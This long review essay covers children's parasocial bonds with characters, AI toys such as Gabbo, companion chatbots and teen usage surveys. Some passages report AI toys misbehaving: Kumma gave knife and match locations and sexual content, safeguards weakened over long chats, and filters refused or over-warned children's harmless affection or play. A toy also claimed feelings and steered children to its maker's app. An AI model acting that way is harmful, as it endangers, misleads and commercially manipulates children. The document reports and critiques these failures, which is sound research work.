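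Reminders may have even less effect on feelings. People cry at films they know are fictional, and de Ruiter's adults knew their companions were software. In *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) argue that AI systems create an illusion of social interaction by responding as if they cared. If the illusion comes from the responses, a child could believe the reminder and remain just as attached.

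A parent might do better than an automatic message, because they can find out what the child has misunderstood. In Denver, the children who most strongly believed that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity in a brain region used to think about other minds when they were alone with it. When a parent was there too, the same children had less activity in that region. Kim and colleagues suggest that the parents helped them make sense of the chatbot. But the session with both the parent and Fluffo always came last, so the children may have just become used to Fluffo. The brain data also came from at most 18 children.

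A proper trial would randomly assign children to hear no reminder, a short label or a fuller explanation from an adult. Researchers would then ask the children separately about the character and the machine, and measure how attached they felt that day and some weeks later.

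## Parasocial attachment to characters and to AI personas

Children grow fond of many characters they know to be fictional, so a child who understands what an AI persona is may still be attached to it. Psychologists have studied such bonds since the 1950s. Most of that work concerns characters and performers on television, who can't hear their fans or remember them.

The idea comes from a 1956 essay by Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl, who wrote that radio, television and films make audiences feel they are meeting the performer in person (quoted in Schiappa, 2005, *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*). They called this para-social interaction. They relied on observation rather than experiments, according to AURA Lab's university overview, *Parasocial interaction*. The overview gives the example of a loyal viewer of the nightly news who talks back to the screen, misses the presenter during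 holidays, trusts the presenter more than a stranger and may grieve when the presenter retires.

Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction, which happens while someone is watching, from a parasocial relationship, which continues when the screen is off. A four-year-old who shouts an answer to the cartoon character Dora the Explorer is engaging in parasocial interaction. If she wonders at bedtime whether Dora is asleep too, she probably has a parasocial relationship with Dora.

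Parasocial relationships are common and usually healthy. *Parasocial relationships in children and teens* (Bond, Dill-Shackleford and colleagues, 2024) calls them "generally normative and adaptive". For *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence* (2017), Gleason, Theran and Newberg asked 151 American pupils, whose average age was nearly 15, how they liked to think of a favourite celebrity of their own sex. About 61% named some kind of relationship, such as friend, sister, teacher or role model. The form may have inflated that figure, because it offered five relationships to circle, but pupils who thought of the star as just a celebrity had to choose "other" and write that in.

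### How a parasocial relationship differs from other bonds

A child makes up what an imaginary companion says, whereas writers and actors decide what a television character says. In a friendship, two people know and can respond to each other. Developmental psychologists define attachment to a caregiver as a young child's tie to a particular adult whom the child seeks out when frightened or hurt. The adult can pick the child up or take her to a doctor, which a cartoon character can't do, though it may be comforting to look at.

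These categories seem to overlap when a child's invented companion is a television character. A five-year-old might have an invisible Dora who comes to nursery with her and refuses to eat peas. The child took Dora from television but invented the nursery visits and the dislike of peas, and she supplies everything this Dora says, so the invisible Dora is an imaginary companion. The same child may also have a parasocial relationship with the Dora in the programme, whose adventures she follows and can't alter. If the broadcaster cancelled the show, she would have no new episodes to follow, but the invisible Dora could still come to nursery.

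Tracy Gleason's Imaginary Lab at Wellesley College studies both parasocial attachments and imaginary companions as imaginary relationships. They differ in whether the child is watching or inventing, and a child can do both with the same character.

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many characters on Character.AI come from films and games such as *Harry Potter* and *Call of Duty*. A child who types to a chatbot version of Harry Potter does more than watch, but she invents only part of the story.

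### How researchers measure the bond

Very young children can't fill in questionnaires, so in 2014 Bond and Calvert asked parents. Parents of children aged 8 or under answered questions online about their child's favourite media character, and the answers fell into three groups. The definitions below follow the Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the research:

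- Attachment is the comfort and security the child gets from the character.
- Character personification is the child's habit of treating the character as having human qualities.
- Social realism is the child's belief that the character exists in real life.

Bond and Calvert found that children whose parents reported a stronger relationship with a character tended to see it more often, respond to it while watching and play with toy versions of it. Their parents also tended to encourage the interest. The link with toys suggests that children often combine watching with inventing, as the girl with the invisible Dora does. But a survey taken at one time can't establish the direction of any of these links. Playing with an Elmo doll may make a child fonder of Elmo, or a child who already loves Elmo may ask for the doll.

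Richards and Calvert added a fourth component in 2016, a child's belief that the character has needs such as food or sleep. Aguiar, Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Parents’ Perceptions of Their Children’s Parasocial Relationships*, keep this component separate but combine attachment and personification into one.

The measure depends on what parents notice, and the British interviews about companions suggest that parents can miss a lot. It also mixes affection with belief, so a seven-year-old who no longer thinks Elmo exists would score lower on social realism even if she liked him as much as ever.

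Using the questionnaire for an AI toy would raise another problem, because some answers that suggest a mistake about Elmo would be correct about the toy. For example, the toy does answer the child and does need to be charged. A high score could therefore reflect a strong bond, a false belief about the toy or an accurate description of it.

### What children get from real and imagined friends

*Social provisions of real and imaginary relationships in early childhood* (Gleason, 2002) reports interviews with 60 four-year-olds who had invisible friends, personified objects or no imaginary companion. The interviewer asked about conflict, practical help, power and nurturance (looking after someone) in their relationships. The children associated their parents with help and their siblings with conflict. Real and imaginary friends provided much the same things, except that children preferred imaginary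 friends as someone to look after.

The kind of companion seems to matter. In *Imaginary companions of preschool children*, Gleason (2000) based the contrast described in the first section, between invisible friends as equals and personified objects as dependants, on interviews with mothers. In the mothers' accounts, the two kinds also differed in how long they lasted. Gleason told Science Friday's *What Should I Do If My Child Has an Imaginary Friend?* that children with the more equal relationships were also "a little tiny bit ahead" of others in understanding friendship, though she could not say which came first.

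The pattern may not hold everywhere. *Prevalence of imaginary companions among Chinese children aged 4 to 6 years*, a study of 266 children, found no link between the type of companion and whether the child treated it as an equal. The American pattern may partly reflect what toys and families there encourage.

An AI persona fits neither role very well. It usually has more information than the child and offers help, as the four-year-olds said their parents did. Some young children have been affectionate towards Gabbo, an AI toy, but affection is compatible with any of these roles. Gleason also suggests that children enjoy being the expert on their companion, since three- and four-year-olds are rarely the expert on anything. A father has to ask his son what an invisible friend had for breakfast, but he can ask a talking toy directly.

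### Learning from a familiar character

The best experimental evidence that these bonds matter comes from toddlers. Children under two often learn poorly from video. In *Toddlers’ Learning From Socially Meaningful Video Characters* (Lauricella, Howard Gola and Calvert, 2011), Sandra Calvert's group at Georgetown University tested whether a familiar character would help. They randomly assigned 48 toddlers aged 21 months to three groups. One watched a video of an Elmo puppet stacking nesting cups in order of size, another watched an unfamiliar puppet do the same, and the third saw no video. The toddlers who watched Elmo did better at the stacking task than those who watched the unfamiliar puppet.

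Elmo might have had other advantages, such as a design that appeals to toddlers, so the group's next experiment made a character familiar to some toddlers but not others. The Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed STEM Studies* reports that one randomly assigned group watched videos of the character and played with it for three months, starting at 18 months old. At 21 months, they watched it demonstrate the stacking task and did significantly better than toddlers who saw no demonstration, whereas toddlers meeting the character for the first time did not. Those who had looked after the character during play, as they might a baby, later scored higher.

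Familiarity could help without any emotional bond. A toddler who has never seen a puppet before may spend the video looking at the puppet and miss what it does with the cups. In a third experiment, with 48 toddlers, two groups had three months to get familiar with an interactive character before the test. The researchers personalised the character to the child in one group, and only that group learned significantly more than the toddlers who saw no demonstration. The children in that group also became more nurturing towards the character over the three months, and the more nurturing children did better on the task.

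Personalising the character seems to have had a benefit that three months of exposure alone did not, which makes this the most relevant of the three experiments to AI toys. The evidence is still limited. The personalised group beat the control group and the other group didn't, but this doesn't show that the personalised group beat the other group, and with only 48 toddlers the difference between them could be small. All three experiments also tested the same skill.

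### When the character answers back

More than six years before the release of ChatGPT, *Children's future parasocial relationships with media characters* (Brunick, Putnam, Calvert and colleagues, 2016) described "intelligent agents" as the next stage of media characters. These were digital companions that could converse and socialise with children and teach them. The paper treated children's bonds with these companions as a continuation of their bonds with television characters.

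Calvert's group tested the idea in studies published in 2020, but had to simulate the intelligence. Children aged 4 to 6 played a maths game in which an on-screen Dora asked them to add one to a number, and a hidden researcher supplied her replies. Across three studies, children who were closer to Dora answered faster. They also talked more about the maths when her replies fitted what they had said.

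In its own summary, the Children's Digital Media Center says children learned the rule best when they had both a stronger bond with the character and fitting replies. But the Digital Wellness Lab notes that children were just as quick with a responsive voice and no character. For this task, getting a sensible reply may have mattered more than whether it came from Dora. The researchers tested the children immediately after the game, so the studies can't show whether the learning lasted.

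Ying Xu, Mark Warschauer and colleagues used software instead of a hidden researcher to have Elinor, a character from American public television, ask science questions during an episode and respond to the answers. Children answered 92.8% of her questions, and 87.8% of those answers were on topic. They did better on a science test afterwards than children who watched without any interaction. Their advantage over children who watched an Elinor who only seemed to respond was smaller and might have been due to chance. Preschool television has used this kind of pretend interaction for decades, with a character who asks a question, pauses and says "That's right!" whatever the child said.

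Studies of voice assistants give mixed evidence on whether children bond with a machine that replies. In *Parent Reports of Young Children's Parasocial Relationships with Conversational Agents* (Hoffman, Owen and Calvert, 2021), the parents of 92 young children reported that their children had close emotional ties to assistants such as Alexa. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues, whose work the Digital Wellness Lab reviews, found that 65% of children aged 6 to 10 thought an assistant could be a friend, yet 83% thought it was all right to sell one. Younger children were more likely to say they would want to spend time with an assistant when lonely.

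Children don't necessarily treat a voice assistant as they would a person. Gampe and colleagues compared children's conversations with a voice assistant and with a human voice. Children told the assistant less about a task and may have been less likely to try again after a misunderstanding. Assistants at that time were much worse at conversation than current language models, so the difference may have narrowed since.

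Most evidence on bonds with characters that use language models comes from adults or from people whose age nobody checked. Ma and colleagues used a language model to help analyse 22,374 Reddit discussions about Character.AI. Users described playing a part in the story while also directing it, adjusting the character until it behaved as they wanted. Some reported becoming attached, and some felt embarrassed about it. People who post about a chatbot are probably keener on it than most users, and the study doesn't show how many children among them felt the same.

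### Whether "parasocial" is still the right word

Parasocial relationships are usually defined as one-sided, which can mean either that only one party can respond to the other or that only one party knows and cares about the other. Both are true of a child's relationship with a television character. An AI persona can respond to the child, so only the second still seems to be true. The software may store details such as the name of the child's hamster, but on the usual view it does not care about the child or the hamster.

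People who keep the old term can argue that the second meaning is the important one and that exchange was always part of the idea. Tukachinsky Forster, in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, defines parasocial interaction as involving a sense of give and take with the media figure, and AI makes that sense stronger. Keeping the term also lets researchers use decades of measures and findings. The Digital Wellness Lab extends the term to AI, defining parasocial relationships as one-way emotional attachments to "a media character or artificially intelligent technology". It cites Horton and Wohl for this definition, although they were writing about broadcasting.

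Çeri and Yılmaz argue for a new category, "pseudo-social," to describe children's bonds with AI, which they say research on television and screen time doesn't capture. Current guidelines would treat an hour watching a fixed video on a tablet the same as an hour talking to a character that adapts to every answer. Çeri and Yılmaz say that genuine reciprocity requires each party's feelings to change in response to the other's, which AI can only imitate.

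Their tablet example is stronger than their definition of reciprocity. An AI persona differs from a television character because it adapts to the individual child, not because it lacks feelings that respond to the child, which Elmo lacks too. This difference is a good reason to measure adaptation, but it doesn't by itself show that the resulting bond is of a different kind.

The choice of term would matter more if the two views led to different expectations about children, and on three points they do.

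The first is how strong the attachment becomes. If it is an ordinary parasocial relationship, its strength should depend mainly on the factors Bond and Calvert identified, such as exposure, toys and parents' encouragement. Children who spent equal time with either a talking or a silent Elmo should then end up about equally fond of him. If being answered creates a different kind of attachment, the children with the talking Elmo should be clearly fonder. The finding that toddlers became more nurturing towards a personalised character gives some support to the second view, but both groups in that experiment had a character that interacted with them, so it tested personalisation rather than conversation.

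Trust is another. A child trusts a television character because she knows and likes it, and nothing she does can test that trust. An AI persona can gain or lose her trust depending on whether it remembers her name. On the new view, trust should therefore vary a great deal between children who use the same product, depending on how their conversations have gone. The German pupils mentioned in the previous section mostly believed that a chatbot wanted to help but were less sure it could keep a secret, which suggests that children's trust also depends on what they are trusting the machine to do.

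The last is grief. When a television series ends, a child can watch old episodes, and her friends have lost the same character. If her bond with an AI persona is like her bond with a television character, losing the persona should cause similar, mostly mild sadness. If the bond is closer to friendship, the loss could be worse, because the conversations were private, the replies were addressed to her alone, and another character with the same name would have no record of them. Researchers could have studied this when Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from minors in 2025, but there seems to be no published study of children's grief over an AI persona. Some children may also keep the character going by themselves as an imaginary companion.

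On present evidence, "parasocial" is still a reasonable word for what a child feels towards a character that can't care about her, but it describes their conversation poorly. In *Loneliness to consumption intention*, Yao, Tian and Kim (2026) surveyed 393 Chinese adults who used companion apps at least twice a week. They divided the bond into three parts: seeing the AI as humanlike, finding it emotionally responsive, and "parasocial intimacy". Measuring responsiveness separately lets researchers find out how much it adds without first agreeing on a name for the whole bond.

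### Teaching and selling

A child's bond with a character gives that character influence. In a talk for Children and Screens (2022), Naomi Aguiar called trust the "linchpin" between imaginary relationships and their real-world consequences. Calvert likewise attributed the Elmo result to the message coming from a trusted "friend" in the Children's Digital Media Center's *Toddlers Learn Early Math Skill from Elmo* (2012).

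Characters can also carry advertising. Lauricella and colleagues cite evidence that pictures of familiar characters such as Elmo made preschoolers prefer the foods being marketed. Brunick and colleagues list food marketing among the ordinary uses of children's characters, along with clothes and games. The same influence might also be used for good. A research plan on Grantome, a database of grants, proposed to introduce children aged 3 to 8 to a new character and study how a bond forms and when it becomes influential, partly in the hope that characters could improve what children eat. Schiappa's hypothesis is that getting to know people from a minority group through television could reduce prejudice, as meeting them can.

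A picture on a cereal box is the same for every child, and a parent can see it. An AI persona could recommend the cereal in a private conversation, just after a child says she is hungry, in the same voice that comforted her the night before. She may not recognise this as advertising because it would sound like everything else the character says.

How well this would work on children is unknown, but two findings suggest companies have reason to try it. Among the adults Yao and colleagues surveyed, those with a stronger bond to the AI were more willing to pay for extras that would enrich the relationship. Wanting to escape from real life made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for the bond. The survey measured what people said they would pay for, not what they bought, and it can't show that the bond caused the willingness.

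The other finding comes from a talking doll that Williams and colleagues tested with children in 2018. Although the doll was less conversational than current AI toys, it changed some children's answers to moral questions, such as whether it is all right to tease another child. It had less influence on what they did, and did not get them to disobey an adult's instruction to leave a box closed until a set time had passed.

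## AI toys and pretend play in early childhood

Until 2026, hardly anyone had studied how young children play with toys that run on language models. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases and found, among 346 results, only seven studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. The seven offered little or no evidence on how the toys affect development. Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that all seven came out between 2019 and 2022. Companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025.

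### The Cambridge study of Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson began to fill this gap with *AI in the Early Years*, a report published in March 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how their team filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at London children's centres. The team concentrated on disadvantaged areas. Each session lasted 6 to 15 minutes, according to the careers site AcademicJobs. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each child and a parent, and the children drew pictures to help them talk about the toy.

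Most of the children liked Gabbo. Some hugged and kissed it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek together. The children also wanted other people to join in, according to *A super-duper awesome pet*, the team's paper on the play sessions. Gabbo was bad at including others and sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. It could not hear anyone while it was talking, and it cut in when a child paused for a second to think. Several children became visibly frustrated.

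Three of Gabbo's replies have attracted most of the attention. In the first, three-year-old Evie offered it an imaginary present. Gabbo said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. When she tried to put it to bed, it said that it never got tired. Both statements were true, but Evie had started a game, and an adult who wanted to join in would have pretended to unwrap the present and admired it.

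Gabbo could pretend on other occasions. *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support* (Restin, 2026) describes a girl called Charlotte who got it to join a spaceship race. Gabbo suggested a countdown and said "Three", Charlotte said "Two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" The software may have been steering Gabbo away from claiming to have a working body, which it would need to open a present but not to count down.

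The second reply went to Joshua, also three, who said he was sad. Gabbo answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and suggested that they keep the fun going. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) explains that the toy had misheard him as saying "you're sad". The reply makes sense as an answer to that, but Joshua had no way of knowing about the mistake. From his side, the toy had heard that he was sad and moved on. Better speech recognition would have prevented this reply, but it would not remove Goodacre's larger worry that a child may tell a toy, instead of a grown-up, about a feeling and then get comfort from neither.

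Charlotte received the third reply when she told Gabbo that she loved it: "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Restin attributes this to a filter on the OpenAI language model behind the toy. The filter is presumably meant to stop romantic conversations, but Charlotte was only being affectionate. Gibson told Dezeen that the reply may have been "overcompensation". She doesn't think a toy should say "I love you" back, but suggested that it might tell the child that this was sweet, explain that it is a toy and doesn't have feelings the way the child does, and offer a hug. She added that families would need to try this out.

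Her suggestion matters because the report also asks regulators to limit how far toys can affirm friendship with young children, according to The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*. If a company applied that limit with a crude filter, its toys would give more replies like the one Charlotte heard.

The AI toy Gabbo refused to play along when Evie gave it a pretend present, but outside any game, it told Joshua that it was happy. It should have done the opposite, because young children are much better at keeping track of their own games than at judging a machine's claims about its feelings. A toy that pretended to open the present and made no claims about its own mood would be more honest and better to play with.

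### What a study of 14 children can show

Fourteen children are enough to establish that these failures happen. If a problem affects one child in ten during a short session, there is a 77% chance that it will appear at least once in a study of this size. A problem that affects one child in a hundred would probably not appear, and the study can't be used to estimate how often a typical toy goes wrong.

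A single session of at most 15 minutes also cannot show whether children become attached to a toy or learn to hide their feelings from their parents. The study had no comparison toy or playmate, and a four-year-old brother might also have refused to open the present. Goodacre herself said the hugs and declarations of love might simply reflect the children's vivid imaginations.

The project also consulted people who work with young children, through focus groups, a workshop and a survey that drew 39 replies. Nearly half of the survey respondents did not know where to find reliable safety information about AI for this age group. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that people in the sector thought AI toys might help with language and communication but should not take on social roles such as friendship. They know young children well but had almost no research on these toys to inform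 their views.

### Older children lose patience

A similar study with older children went worse for the toys. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, ran two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025 for eight children aged 6 to 11. The children played with Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. (This Grok is a plush rocket and has nothing to do with the chatbot of the same name.)

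The children began getting to know the toys by asking about birthdays and favourite colours. One girl hugged her toy after it told the group that its favourite number was seven, and she was disappointed that it had no phone number. A boy tickled a toy's toes and was sorry that it didn't laugh.

The children then had trouble getting the toys to do what they asked. The toys would switch off only if a child said "go to sleep", so "go to bed" had no effect, and one boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, the toys sometimes told them to use Curio's phone app, which two of the boys called advertising. A girl named Nina kept asking Grem for a story, but it either stayed silent or asked "What would you like to do today?", and she decided that it did not work.

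Several children turned against the toys, calling them ugly, dumb and fake, and joking about throwing them in the ocean. The toys responded with compliments and apologies. One boy told his toy that it was evil. When it denied this, he asked whether that was what an evil person would say, and it replied, "You got me there."

Dangol and colleagues worry that children who meet no resistance from a toy may learn that any behaviour is acceptable, and ask whether toys could set limits or signal discomfort. The worry is reasonable but untested. Pretend aggression is an ordinary part of play, and these children may have been rude because they knew nobody would be hurt. A toy that acted hurt would also encourage the belief, already common among young children, that robots have feelings. The toy could instead set a limit by ending the game, without claiming to be upset.

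The eight children belonged to a standing group that helps adults design technology, so their role was partly to find faults. Much of their irritation also came from slow responses and poor turn-taking. The boys had found an Alexa speaker quicker and less likely to interrupt, and when a researcher asked about putting a soft toy on it, one boy said that would be fine. Children might like a better-engineered toy for longer, which would make attachment a more serious question than it was in this study.

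### When children write the character

Curio designed the characters in these two studies, but in *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), children wrote their own. In a two-week summer programme at five American primary schools, 76 children aged 7 to 9 each chose a familiar toy and described its job, personality and rules. They entered these descriptions into a program called ToyTalk, which used them as instructions for a language model. Each child could then talk to the character on a school computer, with a photo of the toy on the screen.

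The team could identify the kind of toy in 71 cases, of which 33 were stuffed animals. Others included cars, dolls, a guitar and a tennis ball. Children mostly gave their toys kind and useful jobs:

| What the toy was for | Share of 71 children |
|---|---|
| Helping and looking after people, such as cleaning or homework | 40.8% |
| Company and emotional support | 22.5% |
| Play, entertainment and adventure | 22.5% |
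| Fantastic powers, such as flying or freezing time | 11.3% |

More than half the children made rules against rudeness, and few asked for a clever toy. The classroom setting may partly explain this emphasis on niceness, since teachers led the activity and the worksheets listed words to choose from.

Once the characters could talk, the children used about 61% of their 2,539 messages to test them, most often checking who the toy was, what it knew or what it could do. One child had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and ordered a burger. The shark told a joke about a burger instead of serving one. Another child asked a toy Lamborghini what would happen if a rock fell on it, and it said its shiny golden body would probably get a tiny scratch.

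ToyTalk ran on a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, a very small model by current standards. If a model that size can play a scratched sports car, Gabbo's refusal to open a present probably reflects how its makers set it up rather than a general limit of language models.

Of the 68 children whose messages the team analysed, 27 went on inventing facts about their toy as they talked to it, and one built up the name "Stitch Hawaii McCauley" over several turns. The researchers found 58 times when a toy clearly failed to do what a child expected. In 36 of these, the toy forgot or contradicted part of its character. The child nearly always corrected it, for instance by saying, "Your name is Will."

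ToyTalk therefore let children make up much of the character themselves, as they do with an imaginary companion. The study had no comparison group and did not measure imagination, so it is unknown whether the toy made them more or less imaginative. The children were also a few years older than those who played with Gabbo in London, and they were testing the toy as part of a classroom exercise.

### What parents hope for and fear

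*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten American parents about a chatbot that would join in pretend play. The parents responded to a description and two storyboards rather than a product their children had used. Nine had a graduate degree and seven had a household income of at least $150,000, so they are a poor guide to parents in general, and the reasons they gave are more informative than how many parents gave them.

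Several of the ten parents admitted that pretend play wears them out. One mother said it took "a lot of mental energy" to put herself in the mind of a child, and seven thought AI could do some of this work for parents. Some wanted it to supply ideas while they played with their children, and others wanted it to occupy the children while they did other things. A few thought it might help a shy or autistic child rehearse a conversation before trying it with other children.

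However, eight parents worried that AI would compete with human company, and nine worried about emotional attachment. Five did not want their children to use this kind of AI, three wanted to play alongside it, and two wanted to know more about how it worked. One father imagined he would feel guilty if an AI did his job.

Another parent objected that a child would never have a conflict with a robot because it would do anything the child said. The children in Washington did have constant conflicts with the toys, but these happened because the toys couldn't recognize what the children said, even words like "go to bed". Conflicts of this kind teach a child little about other people's wishes.

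### Whether a talking toy displaces imagination

A common objection to AI toys is that children have less to imagine when the toy supplies the story. Jason Yip, one of the Washington researchers, said in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that children have always used their own imagination to make toys move and talk, and that now the toy has an "imitation of imagination". GeekWire's *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI stuffed toys* quotes a child in the study on the prospect of an AI bedtime story: "I think it's gonna destroy my dreams as a tiny kid."

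As an argument about harm to development, this depends on four claims:

- Children benefit from pretend play because they do the inventing, and not just because they take part.
- A talking toy supplies ideas that the child would otherwise have come up with.
- Time with the toy replaces the child's own pretend play, and not television or an empty half-hour.
- The child doesn't make up the lost practice at other times.

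The claim about inventing is plausible, but the trials of pretend play gave only weak evidence that pretending improves children's skills, so nobody knows how much inventing a child can lose before their skills suffer. If pretending is like petrol, as Harris and Jalloul suggested, most children may do more of it than they need. But parents don't need a developmental reason to protect a game their child enjoys.

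Whether AI toys take over the inventing seems to depend on the toy and the moment. Evie supplied the ideas and Gabbo rejected them, which spoiled the game but didn't replace it. The toy came closer to taking over when two boys in Washington told Grok, "Stop. You're arrested." It went on talking, so they dropped the police game and asked it for jokes, one of the things it kept offering. In the home that Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe, by contrast, the children tied a bow on their AI toy and tucked it into a doll's bed among the stuffed animals, much as they might have done with a silent toy.

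The toy will replace different activities in different families. Some parents whom Oh and colleagues interviewed saw AI as an alternative to YouTube, and if it replaced only YouTube, a child might pretend more than before. An expert who spoke to NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) was more concerned that AI toys could crowd out relationships with people. That concern would apply even if a toy had no effect on the child's imagination.

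No study seems to have directly tested whether AI toys reduce children's own pretending, so the nearest evidence comes from older media. In the 1980s Patricia Greenfield and colleagues gave children a story on radio or television, stopped it before the end and asked them to finish it. Children who heard the radio version added more new elements. This fits the idea that children invent more when a medium supplies less, although the radio group may simply have remembered the story less well and filled in the gaps.

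Television can also disrupt play without supplying any story. Marie Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2008 that children aged one to three played with their toys for shorter stretches and concentrated less when a quiz show for adults was on in the background. In a study published in 2016, Anna Sosa recorded 26 parents playing with babies aged 10 to 16 months. The parents spoke about 40 words a minute with electronic toys that talked or made sounds, compared with 56 with traditional toys and 67 with books. The toys' noises seem to have replaced some of the parents' talk.

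None of those toys could answer a child, and the babies in Sosa's study were too young for the kind of stories at issue. An AI toy might do better because it can respond to what the child says, or worse because it can talk much more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning families to get an AI toy with its voice on, the same toy with its voice off, or no toy. After two months, they could film the children playing without the toy and ask them to make up a story. Until then, the best-supported part of the objection is that talking toys can interrupt play and reduce how much parents say, while the claim that they weaken a child's imagination is a guess.

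### Learning from a machine that asks questions

The best evidence that a talking machine can help young children comes from shared reading. Children understand a story better when an adult stops to ask them about it and responds to their answers. In an experiment published in 2022, Ying Xu, Mark Warschauer and colleagues tested whether a machine could help in the same way. Either a conversational agent or an adult read a story to 117 children aged three to six, with or without asking questions along the way.

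Children who got questions understood the story better, and the agent's questions helped about as much as the adult's. They also led children to talk more about the story and less about other things. With only about 29 children in each of the four groups, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the human reader.

An earlier experiment by the same group did find a difference in how children talked. The 90 children understood a story about equally well whether they read with a machine or an adult. But they gave the adult longer, more varied and more relevant answers, while they spoke more clearly to the machine. A comprehension test alone would not show this difference, which matters because practice in talking is one of the main reasons to read with a small child.

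These gains don't seem to depend much on a persona. The agent was a reading partner and did not play a character in the story. In the maths game with Dora, children were just as quick when a responsive voice replaced her. The personalised character that helped toddlers may be an exception, but those children were under two. For preschoolers, the useful part is a good question followed by a reply that fits the answer.

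A character may still help by getting a reluctant child to talk. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who works on early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier with a social robot, but still need to learn to read in front of people. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work with similar advice for autistic children, recommending that home robots guide the child toward interacting with a parent or friend and gradually do less themselves.

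The reading experiments also tested software that researchers had written for one story, with questions they had prepared. A commercial toy that chats about anything is a different product. There seems to be no published trial that randomly gave children such a toy and then tested their language or comprehension, so advertising that calls one educational claims more than the evidence supports.

### Safety tests and what makers changed

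In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported its tests of Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy took its toys off sale to review them, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy resumed selling the bear before the end of the month and said it had strengthened the safeguards.

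Dangol and colleagues note that independent evaluations have found that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. A toy could therefore pass a test of ten quick questions but fail after an hour of conversation, and a child may well talk to a favourite toy for that long.

Other tests have found different faults. Spichak reports that Miiloo, a toy that runs on the Chinese model DeepSeek, scolds anyone who asks why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. Common Sense Media found that AI toys switched on when they shouldn't, struggled with some children's speech and gave inconsistent answers. It also judged that the "parental insights" in the toys' apps, which claim to assess a child's development, were often inaccurate. This is a problem for parents like those Oh and colleagues interviewed, some of whom were counting on summaries and alerts for oversight.

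Security has been a problem too. In January 2026, two researchers found that they could read about 50,000 conversations between children and Bondu toys, because anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's web portal. Bondu took the portal offline within minutes of hearing about the flaw and added a proper login by the next day.

Makers can fix a security hole like that quickly, but replies are harder to get right because a safeguard can itself produce something frightening. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* reports on a malfunctioning toy that told children, "I can't help with killing you." This looks like a refusal that software generated after wrongly flagging something harmless. The warning Charlotte got probably arose the same way, but the toy's sentence would be much harder to explain to a child.

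Test results also go out of date quickly, because a company can replace the model behind a toy at any time. Goodacre wants packaging to name the model and describe its safeguards. That would help parents when they buy a toy, but a toy that updates over the internet may later run a different model from the one on the label.

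## Companion chatbots and role play in the teenage years

Teenagers mostly do character play with AI by typing, on companion apps or with general assistants. These conversations can last for hours, turn romantic and go on without any adult knowing. The most serious accusations against AI personas concern this kind of play, and they include lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

### How many teenagers use AI companions

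*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) describes a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month, but only 13% used one every day. The 72% figure is the most widely quoted.

The researchers defined AI companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters" that someone can text or talk with at any time. They gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but also counted ChatGPT and Claude if a teenager used them as companions. One of the activities they listed was chatting about "anything on your mind", so a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT what to do about a quarrel with a friend could reasonably have said yes to using an AI companion.

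Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* surveyed 1,458 American teenagers about five months later, and only 64% said they used chatbots of any kind. Companions are one kind of chatbot, so the share of teenagers who use them can't really be larger than that. The samples differed, but the earlier survey's broad definition of companions probably explains much of the discrepancy. In Pew's survey, 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

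Newer surveys give higher figures but have the same problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of American teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly, although only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot". NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, an American mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

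The JED figure is about five times Pew's 12% for emotional support, and a year's growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The JED figure covers a much wider range of behaviour. A 15-year-old told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be fine. He was using a chatbot while anxious, but he wasn't treating it as a friend.

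### What teenagers do with them

Robb and Mann also asked the teenagers how they used or thought of AI companions. Respondents could choose several answers, and the percentages are of all 1,060:

| Use | Share of teenagers |
|---|---|
| Practising conversation or social skills | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
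| Romance or flirting | 8% |

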